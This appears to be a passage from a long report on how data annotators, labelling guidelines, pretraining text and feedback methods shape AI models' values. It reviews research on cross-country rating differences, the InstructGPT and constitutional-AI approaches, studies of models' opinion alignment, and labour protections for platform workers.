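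Miceli and Posada also studied three platforms that employed Venezuelans working from home in *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022). They analysed 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews between 2019 and 2021. Many of the documents contained American assumptions. One task listed "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian" and "Indian" as racial categories, which made little sense to many of the Latin Americans who had to apply them. A worker whom the researchers call Gonzalo said that a client would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and would mark the label wrong if an annotator did. The client's view went into the dataset, even though the annotator disagreed and belonged to the group under attack.

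Workers had strong reasons to comply with clients' instructions. Clients warned that they would ban workers who gave poor answers and withhold their pay, and platform workers had no way to send comments to clients. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned a minimum of between $5 and $12, so a banned worker could also lose money already earned. One client told workers "We value your individual opinion" and threatened them with a ban in the same instructions. On another platform, trainers told recruits to think like a machine.

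This suggests that weak labour protection may limit annotators' influence over the labels. An annotator whom a platform can expel overnight will label as the client wishes, whereas one with a secure contract can argue with less risk. If so, moving work to a country with weak labour law would do more to strengthen the client's control over the labels than to bring that country's values into them. Nobody has tested this by comparing secure and insecure annotators on the same task.

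Miceli and Posada's fieldwork has limits. They found many of their Venezuelan interviewees through online workers' groups and personal referrals, and interviews can't show how often annotators would have chosen differently if left alone. Most of the tasks also had fixed categories, whereas in preference labelling raters choose the better answer, which may leave more to their judgement. Deference to clients does not seem unique to Latin America. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation published between 2020 and 2025, describes workers across poorer countries who guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay.

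### How far raters differ by country

To measure the effect of country, researchers need people in different places to judge the same material. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to analyse D3CODE, the largest dataset of this kind. The team recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped the countries into eight regions, and asked each person to rate about 40 English social media comments from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive).

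Ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in both Oceania and the group of East and South-East Asian countries that included China. The largest gap, 0.39 points, is a little under a third of the typical spread of ratings within a region. This gap remained when the researchers controlled separately for age, gender and social status.

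Country nevertheless explained little of the variation in people's ratings. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) also measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. People in sub-Saharan Africa agreed only slightly more with each other (0.14) than with people elsewhere (0.10).

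Despite these figures, location can still matter, because a developer doesn't rely on one rater. Averaging many people's labels reduces individual differences but not a tendency shared across a country. With a single rater, the variance due to individuals is about 14 times the variance due to country. If a developer averages the ratings of 14 people from one country, the two are about equal, and with more raters country matters more. A modest national difference is therefore most likely to affect the model when a large workforce is in one place.

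D3CODE also tested guidelines on a small scale, by giving half the participants a one-sentence definition of "extremely offensive" language. The definition reduced the regional differences but did not remove them. The F statistic, which compares variation between regions with variation within them, was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it. A commercial client would supply pages of examples, correct people's mistakes and dismiss those who kept making them, so the study probably understates how much guidelines can reduce regional differences.

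The study may also overstate how much raters disagree on ordinary material. The researchers chose many of the comments because they had divided earlier annotators or mentioned religion, gender or sexuality. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found one comment about transgender athletes offensive, while majorities in the other four regions did not. The participants were survey respondents rather than trained annotators, and none lived in Kenya, the Philippines or Venezuela.

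The other main dataset, DICES, is closer to the work developers buy because its raters judged the safety of a chatbot's replies. For the larger part of the dataset, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) recruited 173 people in the United States and India. Each of the 990 conversations received 60 to 70 ratings, while most projects collect three to five.

How a developer recruits raters may matter as much as where. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues recruited Indian and American raters through two platforms. An early analysis found that the Indian raters disagreed with each other about twice as much as the Americans did, but Americans from one platform disagreed nearly as much (0.043 on the paper's measure of distance) as Indians from the other (0.045). Of 19 raters who did the task twice, four months apart,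 11 changed at least ten of their answers. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) models the DICES ratings by race, age, gender and education, but has no separate estimate for country.

For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched more than 1,000 papers and found eight safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and their geographical background. They grouped countries by answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, then checked whether a rater's cultural group improved predictions that already used age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. It did in six of the eight datasets. Cultural group removed a further 6.5% of the variation between raters in DICES, 4.8% in D3CODE and an average of 4.6% across all eight.

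The controls are weaker than they sound. All the raters in the DICES group that represents India reported the same ethnicity, so it is hard to separate ethnicity from country in the data, and D3CODE did not record ethnicity at all. Another dataset, on how severe people find different kinds of harm, did include the Philippines. Accounting for cultural group removed 3.2% of the variation in that dataset.

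Saakyan and colleagues also counted the items that only one cultural group would probably judge unsafe, which made up about 10% of most of the datasets, or about 3% under a stricter threshold. DICES had 130 such items out of 990. Only the group representing India objected to 107 of them, and only the American group objected to the other 23. On this evidence, a developer that replaced American raters with Indian ones, and let them use their own judgement, would get a more cautious model. D3CODE supports this, since Indians, Egyptians, Brazilians and Argentines were among the most likely to call a comment offensive.

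### How OpenAI screened its labellers

Developers rarely let raters use their own judgement freely. The best-documented example is still OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project.

OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of answers themselves, then had applicants label the same ones. They looked for people who agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a flexible cut-off of 75% agreement on each. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded, and said which cultural groups' sensitivities they could judge well. Once hired, labellers followed OpenAI's written instructions and asked its researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room.

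OpenAI changed its instructions to labellers during the InstructGPT project. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. The same people could therefore prefer different answers in different months because OpenAI had changed its priorities. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that the researchers were aligning the model partly to their own preferences.

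Even so, two labellers chose the same answer in only about 73% of comparisons. If every comparison had been equally hard, each labeller would have picked the less common answer about one time in six. Some of those choices were probably between similar answers, but screening and instructions clearly hadn't made the labellers interchangeable.

OpenAI also hired a second group that had not passed the screening test and produced no training data. Its members agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more often than the first group, and preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often. Separately, OpenAI divided its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the group left out, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the four training groups.

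The reward model had therefore learned little that was specific to individual labellers. Their countries may still have mattered, because the second group came through the same vendors. If both groups shared a national outlook, the model would predict both equally well. Testing the effect of location would require a new group from another country, working under the same instructions.

In the same year, by contrast, Anthropic mostly let its US-based crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on only about 63% of comparisons. In the early data for which both the workforce and the instructions are known, American raters had the most freedom, and workforces with many raters from poorer countries had the least.

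### What happens when raters disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula links raters' choices to scores, so it can be used to calculate how much a guideline can change those scores. If a share P of raters choose answer A over answer B, the best-fitting difference between A's score and B's is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P).

If 70% of raters choose A over B with probability 0.8 and the other 30% do so with probability 0.3, the pooled rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, so A scores 0.62 points higher than B. That gap matches neither group's view, since the first group alone would put A ahead by 1.39 points and the second would put B ahead by 0.85.

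If the guidelines require B, and 90% of labels comply while the other 10% follow the raters' own taste, the rate for A falls to 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065 and the score gap becomes −2.67. The table also covers a workforce with the two groups' shares reversed and one that follows the guidelines less often.

| Workforce | Guideline | Rate for A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% first group | None | 0.65 | 0.62 |
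| 30% first group | None | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| 70% first group | Requires B, 90% comply | 0.065 | −2.67 |
| 30% first group | Requires B, 90% comply | 0.045 | −3.06 |
| 70% first group | Requires B, 60% comply | 0.26 | −1.05 |

Changing the workforce changes which answer wins when there is no guideline, but with a guideline B wins by a wide margin in either workforce. In the 70/30 workforce, B overtakes A once just over 23% of labels follow the guideline, so compliance doesn't need to be high.

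Screening can have a similar effect without any instructions. If the client hired only from the first group, the rate for A would rise from 0.65 to 0.8 and the gap from 0.62 to 1.39. This would not require any rater to change their mind or the work to move to another city.

Raters can share influences other than culture. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same formula to argue that stress could shift preferences. For example, a rater who has spent weeks reading violent text might start to favour soothing answers. If most of the workforce is under the same strain, collecting more labels won't cancel the effect. Weak health and safety protection could then alter a model even if raters everywhere had identical values. The paper proposes tests but has no experimental results, and it notes that most public evidence of strain concerns moderation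 and safety labelling rather than preference ranking.

### Where guidelines leave room for judgement

A guideline can override raters' judgement only where it gives a clear answer. It might forbid instructions for making a bomb but not specify how blunt an assistant should be with someone whose business plan is bad. Raters then have to use their own sense of manners, and the client can't easily tell a wrong label from an honest difference of taste. If the client checks labels against the majority view instead, the larger group of raters sets the standard.

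Some clients ask for local judgement on purpose. The raters for *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several Asian countries, decided whether an answer encouraged harm or illegal acts "within the legal and social context of the target locale". Raters in Delhi and Taipei could both follow that instruction and give opposite labels. The researchers kept some control by requiring raters to consult written standards in borderline cases. The Indian group had only 12 people, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English, so one person's opinion could strongly affect the labels.

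For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers went further and let raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose the subject. They asked people to talk to a model about something important to them or something that represented their values. Raters can only choose among the answers on the screen, so if those all reflect the same outlook, a rater who holds another can't express it. The researchers addressed this limit, which guidelines don't mention, by prompting the model to write answers that represented diverse values.

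In commercial preference labelling, the developer's model normally writes the answers that raters compare. The developer therefore influences the result before rating begins, even where the guidelines are loose.

Giving raters more say doesn't remove the need for common rules. For *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) ran workshops in which journalists and activists jointly labelled news reports about violence against women. They wanted to avoid the usual hierarchy, in which a small group of researchers writes the categories and others apply them. They still had to limit how much context participants considered and work towards what they call a "tactical consensus". It is hard to train a model on labels that mean different things to different raters, so somebody has to settle the definitions, and the workshops changed who took part in that.

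Raters' own values are therefore most likely to reach a model through questions of tone, humour, politics, religion and manners, where guidelines are vague and people in different countries disagree. Developers have most often sent low-wage countries simple labelling with fixed categories, which is least likely to pass on raters' values.

### Written principles in place of raters

With AI feedback, a model makes the choice instead of a rater. In constitutional AI, the version Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model estimates which of two answers better fits a written principle. Anthropic drew the principle for each comparison at random from a set of 16 about harm, and still used human raters to judge helpfulness.

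In the earlier example, a labelling model that gave B a probability of 0.95 would produce a score gap of −2.94, slightly beyond the gap a 90% obedient workforce produced. The developer's staff could also change thousands of labels by rewriting one sentence and rerunning the model. With human raters, they would have to retrain everyone and check that they had understood.

The people who write the principles therefore gain much of the influence that raters lose. In January 2026 Anthropic published a far longer constitution for its Claude models, which its staff wrote after consulting outside experts. OpenAI has also trained models to follow its written safety policies, using another model to grade the answers. The views of a few dozen employees in San Francisco probably shape the behaviour these documents cover more than the views of thousands of annotators abroad do.

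Human raters still have some influence on the labels. If they supplied a fifth of the labels in the example, without a guideline, and the model supplied the rest, the pooled rate for A would be 0.17 and the gap −1.59. B would still win, but by much less. The labelling model may also have been trained on human preferences at an earlier stage, so its labels may reflect what raters years earlier took a word like "respectful" to mean.

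More often, people now check labels that a machine has already produced. Munir and colleagues found that these workers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort. A rater who might have chosen A without a suggestion may accept B if a model has already selected it.

Developers can't assume that a model will supply the missing perspectives. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four models could predict how different cultural groups would judge the same text. On the D3CODE dataset, none consistently did better than a rule that called everything unsafe. All four models were small, and stronger ones may do better. A classifier had some success at identifying items on which cultures would disagree, which would let a developer use its human raters only for those.

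Another option is to let more people write the principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Only about half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own.

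## Whose views do the trained models match?

Four of the 18 labellers who told OpenAI their nationality in 2022 were Filipino and four were Bangladeshi. Yet when researchers ask chatbots opinion-poll questions, the answers usually resemble those of Americans and other people in rich Western countries. This may be because clients' guidelines and screening remove raters' values before they reach the model, or because raters influence the model less than other inputs do, especially the text it learns from before anyone rates its answers.

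We can't tell where a model's views came from just because they resemble Americans' views, since American web text, researchers and raters would each produce an American-sounding model. The most informative studies compare the same model before and after preference training, or train identical models on different people's choices.

### Scoring a model against a country

The usual method starts with a multiple-choice question from an international poll. Researchers put the question to the model, record how probable each answer is, and compare those percentages with each country's results. A common score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

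similarity = 1 − ½ × [Σ p log₂(p/m) + Σ q log₂(q/m)]

For each answer, p is the model's share, q is the country's share and m is the average of the two. The score is 1 if the model and the country answer identically, and 0 if they have no answer in common. Suppose the question is whether divorce can be justified:

| | Justifiable | Not justifiable | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 10% | |
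| Country A | 70% | 30% | 0.95 |
| Country B | 30% | 70% | 0.70 |

Researchers average such scores over hundreds of questions.

A model can score higher by answering at random than by always giving the majority's answer. If a country splits 60–40, the random model scores 0.99 and the majority model scores 0.76. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) that many models favoured whichever option was labelled "A", and that their answers were close to random once the researchers shuffled the options. Those models then appeared to represent whichever group had the most evenly divided opinions.

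Polls also make models choose from fixed answers, which users rarely ask them to do. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models gave different answers when they could write freely, and that rewording a question could change the answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi than in English, so a score based on English prompts may not reflect the answers a Hindi speaker gets.

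### From GPT-3 to Chinese models

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test built from 15 American polls, and compared models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained only on text were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. Most of OpenAI's labellers had degrees, so their views may have influenced the models. But the influence may also have come from OpenAI's researchers, who were highly educated too and wrote the labellers' guidelines.

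*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys. An Anthropic model answered most like people in the United States and some European and South American countries. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises similar results for OpenAI's models. In one study covering 65 countries, GPT-3.5's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay.

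Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States, but most of the labellers who answered OpenAI's survey were not American. If raters' nationality were the main influence, the two companies' models should have matched the views of different countries. The comparison is loose because the studies used different questions and OpenAI never described the raters for GPT-3.5.

An older experiment suggests that the American tilt began before human feedback. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) tested GPT-3 on texts from several countries that expressed strong values. When the model's output altered those values, it often moved them towards the dominant American view. The original GPT-3 had learned only from text, so raters weren't needed for such a tilt. The study was exploratory and used a small number of passages, so it doesn't show how strong the tilt was.

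China is a better comparison, since Chinese developers seldom send annotation abroad. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. The models answered a questionnaire about moral principles and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified.

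All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese participants. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher on a scale from −1 to 1, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the gap only slightly. Much of the gap came from a few subjects. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants, and less accepting of corporal punishment.

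The results from the moral questionnaire are harder to interpret, because the average Chinese response was slightly closer to the responses of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. In the other half of the study, which used the World Values Survey, five models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, repeatedly declined to answer some questions, such as the one on abortion, so Haslett and colleagues left them out of the main comparison.

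If the Chinese models' raters were mostly Chinese, their values had little effect on these answers. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned American values from English web text or from the output of American models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. If that is true, American raters could have influenced a Chinese model indirectly, so the comparison does not rule out feedback as a cause.

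*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) reached a very different result by comparing models' positions on United Nations resolutions with the votes of the Security Council's five permanent members, instead of with public opinion. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were least similar to the United States. On resolutions from this century, they agreed most often with China (84% to 89% on the study's measure), though a second method placed them nearest to Russia. DeepSeek was closest to France by both methods. A general tendency to agree could explain much of this, because the three American models supported most resolutions, while the United States often votes against the majority. Still, a model can share Americans' views on divorce without sharing their government's foreign policy.

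Models can also describe views that they don't express by default. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the values of 40 countries. It found them better at placing countries by their values than at tracking how those values had changed. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) examines whether naming one of 13 countries moves a model's answers closer to that country's. In earlier research on OpenAI's models, naming a country improved the match for more than 70% of countries. A model may therefore be able to describe how Jordanians tend to answer and still respond more like an American when nobody mentions Jordan.

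### Before and after preference training

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared public models at successive stages of training. It used 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions, each with answers from people in the United States, China, Jordan, Nigeria, Brazil, Germany and Australia. The table shows, in percentage points of similarity, how much closer Meta's Llama 2 was to Americans than to people in three of the other countries.

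| Compared with | Text-trained Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

Llama 2 matched Nigerians' views more closely than Americans' before the later training, but the order reversed afterwards. The other model families showed similar trends. The Americans' position relative to Germans, Australians and Brazilians hardly changed.

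These results show that training after the web-text stage can move a model's opinions closer to American ones, but they don't show that human raters caused the shift. Llama 2 Chat was the only one of the four chat models trained on human preferences, and Meta had not released the version from just before that step, so the step's effect could not be isolated. GPT-4 supplied the feedback for the other three, so their shift towards American opinion did not require human raters. The small gaps between countries after the web-text stage may also be misleading, because a model that answers almost at random will resemble every country about equally.

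Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model for Starling, one of the chat models trained on GPT-4's feedback. They gave it 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag, and ranked countries by the scores it gave each possible answer. The ranking correlated strongly with how favourably Americans rated 21 countries in a 2017 poll (0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). Starling itself did not rank countries this way and stayed close to other models built on the same base. Few training prompts were probably about such topics, so the reward model had little opportunity to influence Starling's answers to them.

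In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 about 11 contested topics at each stage of training and recorded whether the answers were supportive, neutral or opposed. The biggest changes came in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate sample replies. On immigration, one Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of this stage. The sample replies came from GPT-3.5 and were mostly neutral.

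Preference training then changed much less. It used two popular datasets, one containing GPT-4's feedback and the other the choices of Anthropic's American crowd workers. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect "minimal to no value drift", which understates some of their results, since one method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. But they argue convincingly that a rater's choice carried little information about values, because the two answers in a pair usually differed in length, tone or style and rarely in the view expressed.

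To test this, the researchers created pairs of answers in which one supported a position and the other opposed it. When the labels favoured support for immigration, training the model directly on the pairs raised the share of supportive answers by 53 percentage points. The standard reinforcement learning method barely changed the share, largely because it penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. Preference labels can therefore change a model's values, but only if the answers differ in the position they take and the training method allows the change.

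A reward model's scores depend on more than its raters, because developers build it from a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data. When the two models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest.

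Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical labels. The gap between the models narrowed during training but did not close with 77,000 comparisons. With about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, the difference between Llama and Gemma mostly disappeared, although reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Commercial developers may have enough feedback to further reduce what reward models inherit from their base models. Meta, for example, collected over a million human comparisons for Llama 2. The experiments measured preferences for single words in fairly small models, so they can't show how much of a country's outlook would remain after training.

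Outsiders can't repeat most of these tests on current commercial models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which studied the choices of 20 models, notes that researchers who lack access to a model as it was after text training can't tell which preferences emerged at that stage.

### Training on different people's choices

PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) is the best-known attempt to collect preferences from many countries without a client's guidelines. The researchers paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries £9 an hour to talk to 21 models and score their answers. They encouraged participants to raise subjects that mattered to them or divided people where they lived.

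The ranking of models changed with the raters' region. One version of Llama fell seven places among participants from Asia, while a model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among those from Africa. But rankings from samples of 100 people were noisy even before Kirk and colleagues divided participants by region, and participants chose their own topics, which could favour different models. All of them spoke English, and the sample leaned towards White, Western and educated people. PRISM shows that a developer might choose a different model after asking people in a different region, but the researchers did not train a model to see what it would learn from them.

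*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM's data to tune seven copies of one public reward model, each on labels from a different country: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The researchers then checked how often each copy predicted the choices of other raters from the same country.

After tuning, the reward model's average accuracy in predicting people's choices rose from 58.6% to 62.1%; random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The gain was largest for Mexico (51.6% to 60.9%), while accuracy for South Africa fell from 64.1% to 61.8%. Before tuning, the model had predicted South Africans' choices better than those of Australians, Canadians or New Zealanders, so it did not simply fit rich English-speaking countries best.

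Some of the improvement may be unrelated to nationality. PRISM's conversations are unusually controversial, so a reward model might predict Mexican participants' choices better after training on any PRISM labels, including Canadian ones. Oh and colleagues did not compare against a copy tuned on another country's labels, so they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from learning Mexican preferences and how much from familiarity with this kind of conversation.

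Differences between raters can also affect the finished model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They trained matching copies of seven models on ratings from different social groups. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, and copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'.

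Those effects are modest, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did the scoring. The raters judged answers about gender-related subjects from a model without safety training, so they probably had more to disagree about than they would in a commercial task. Ali and colleagues had raters in two countries but did not train separate American and German models. *CARE* (2025) comes closer to testing national differences, since it tuned Llama on preferences about Chinese, Arabic and Japanese culture. Performance on general benchmarks hardly changed, so teaching a model local preferences need not make it less capable. But a model can answer questions about Japanese customs more accurately without its stated opinions matching those of Japanese people.

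None of these studies compares the values of otherwise identical chat models trained on labels produced under the same guidelines in different countries, such as Kenya and the United States.

### Choices that never appear on the screen

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper from the Community Alignment project, explains why even a large and diverse group of raters may have little effect on a model's values. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or security versus self-expression.

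People's choices varied widely within every country. The 21 models' answers varied less, and in English they almost always leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. By the researchers' measure, the models' answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. A rater who always preferred traditional answers could therefore choose one in only about one comparison in seven.

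The researchers then tested whether consistent labels could overcome this. They used GPT-4o to choose the answer that best fitted a given value, such as tradition, and trained two Llama models on its choices. With ordinary sets of answers, the trained models did little better than the originals at expressing that value. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers expressing diverse values, the trained models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

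In this experiment, every label came from the same judge and supported the same value, and no guidelines opposed it. The model still failed to learn that value because of the answers the judge had to choose from. Real raters disagree and make mistakes, so they would probably have even less influence on the model.

The project's public dataset uses the more varied answers. It contains over 233,000 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, by 3,603 people in the five countries. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, far more than most data workers in poorer countries, and the dataset includes nobody from Kenya, the Philippines or Venezuela.

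### Did "delve" come from African raters?

In early 2024 readers noticed that scientific papers were using the word "delve" much more often, apparently because researchers were writing with ChatGPT. *Delving into ChatGPT Usage in Academic Writing through Excess Vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2024) found "delves" in biomedical abstracts more than 20 times as often as expected from earlier trends.

In the *Guardian* that April, the journalist Alex Hern wrote that "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that African workers who supplied examples and feedback could therefore have taught the model to use it. If so, the model would write a little like the low-paid workers who trained it.

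The word's high frequency in Nigerian writing shows that Nigerian raters might have liked it, but not that OpenAI employed enough of them to influence its models. The 18 labellers who gave their nationality for InstructGPT included one Zimbabwean and no Nigerians or Kenyans. Sama's Kenyan workers sorted harmful passages for OpenAI and did not choose between chatbot answers. OpenAI has not described the raters for its later models, and Scale AI, one of its suppliers, recruited in Kenya and Nigeria until 2024, so African raters may have contributed. But Nigerian and Kenyan English mostly follow British spelling, while ChatGPT normally uses American spelling, so any African influence would have had to affect its vocabulary without affecting its spelling.

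*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) examines several possible causes and finds it hard to tell how much each contributes. Its comparison of models before and after feedback training was consistent with a role for human feedback. But in an exploratory online experiment, participants seemed to react differently to "delve" than to other words that chatbots overuse, such as "intricate". A later paper by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), imitated the feedback process and found that people preferred versions of a text that contained some of these words. This strengthens the case that feedback causes the overuse, but not that the overuse originates in Africa, since people elsewhere may also find such words impressive.

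Feedback can pass on style more easily than values because almost every comparison involves style. Two answers may take the same position on immigration but differ in length, formality or organisation. Guidelines are also unlikely to forbid a harmless word. In PRISM, longer answers and numbered lists tended to score higher, although the features Kirk and colleagues tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

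Training can also turn a preference too slight for any rater to notice into a habit that readers recognise immediately. If raters choose an answer containing "delve" 55% of the time, all else being equal, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score advantage of about 0.20. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning from feedback, training multiplies an answer's odds by exp(β × score), where a higher β lets the model move further from its starting point. With β at 10, that advantage multiplies the odds of the word appearing by about 7.4.

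The same calculation would apply to a preference for religious or traditional answers if the reward model learned one, but it usually can't because few of the pairs offer a choice between such an answer and another kind.

### Filtered out or outweighed?

The evidence suggests that raters' values shape a model's views less than other inputs do. GPT-3 made texts more American before OpenAI used human feedback, and Chinese models answer like Americans although Chinese companies mostly use Chinese annotators. In the studies that track models through each stage of training, web text and sample replies influence a model's positions more than ordinary preference labels do. Much of the web text comes from the United States, and other models often write the sample replies.

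Raters' views are also filtered, partly because web text and sample replies largely determine which answers the model gives them to rate. Raters may therefore be unable to express their views even where the guidelines leave the choice open. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes InstructGPT's labellers as an extension of its designers' judgement, which would further limit the labellers' influence.

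Poorer countries supply much of the world's annotation, but nobody outside the companies knows what share of preference labels they supply. If most of those labels come from North Americans, the raters belong to the same population whose views the model resembles, which would explain why workers in poorer countries seem to have little influence on it.

On present evidence, moving preference labelling from Ohio to Nairobi would probably change a model's answers to poll questions very little if the guidelines and the method of generating answers stayed the same. It could affect the model's tone and vocabulary more. A developer that wanted a model to reflect Kenyan values would have to hire Kenyan raters and give them a choice between answers that differ in those values.

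## Can rich-country law follow the work, and would that help the workers?

A Kenyan court can hold a foreign client responsible for workers in Nairobi, but it can't stop the client from sending its next order to Accra. A law tied to the company that buys the work would be harder to avoid, because it would apply wherever the annotators lived. Some existing rules come close to this, although legislators wrote most of them for couriers or factory workers.

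| | Who has duties | Annotators in poorer countries | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention 193 | Countries that ratify it, which must regulate platforms | Covered if their own country ratifies | June 2027 at the earliest |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platforms with workers in the EU | Not covered | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| EU due diligence directive | Very large companies that are based or sell in the EU | Covered as part of the supply chain | Companies must comply from July 2029 |
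| French duty of vigilance law | Large French companies | Covered at subsidiaries and regular subcontractors | In force since 2017 |
| GDPR right of access | Organisations subject to the GDPR | Disputed | In force since 2018 |
| Fairwork scores | Nobody | Covered if Fairwork assesses their employer | Voluntary |

### A convention for platform workers

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. On 12 June 2026 it adopted Convention 193, its first binding standard on platform work. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Jeffrey Vogt of the Solidarity Center, a labour-rights organisation, the only governments that voted against it were the United States and New Zealand.

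A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and this one takes effect a year after the second ratification. Unions are pressing governments to ratify it. BWI's *Mauritius* describes a September 2026 meeting between union leaders and the country's labour minister, and *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention* (Ecaldre, 2026) covers a similar campaign in the Philippines. Ratification by the Philippines would matter more for AI, since many Filipinos do data work. The United States, home to Scale, Surge and most leading developers, is unlikely to ratify a convention it voted against.

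Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), a person can count as a platform worker whether employed or self-employed. Governments must take steps to prevent occupational disease, let workers leave a job that puts them in serious and imminent danger, and give them access to the data that platforms hold about them. When an automated system suspends an account or withholds pay, the worker can ask for a review. That could help annotators whom a platform's software bans for poor work, but it would have done little for the Kenyans who lost access to Remotasks, because Scale's managers presumably made that decision themselves.

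De Stefano, who assisted the workers' delegates in the negotiations, reads the right to leave dangerous work as covering online workers exposed to harmful content. Courts may disagree, because "imminent" danger describes a courier in a storm better than an annotator whose health declines over months of reading about abuse.

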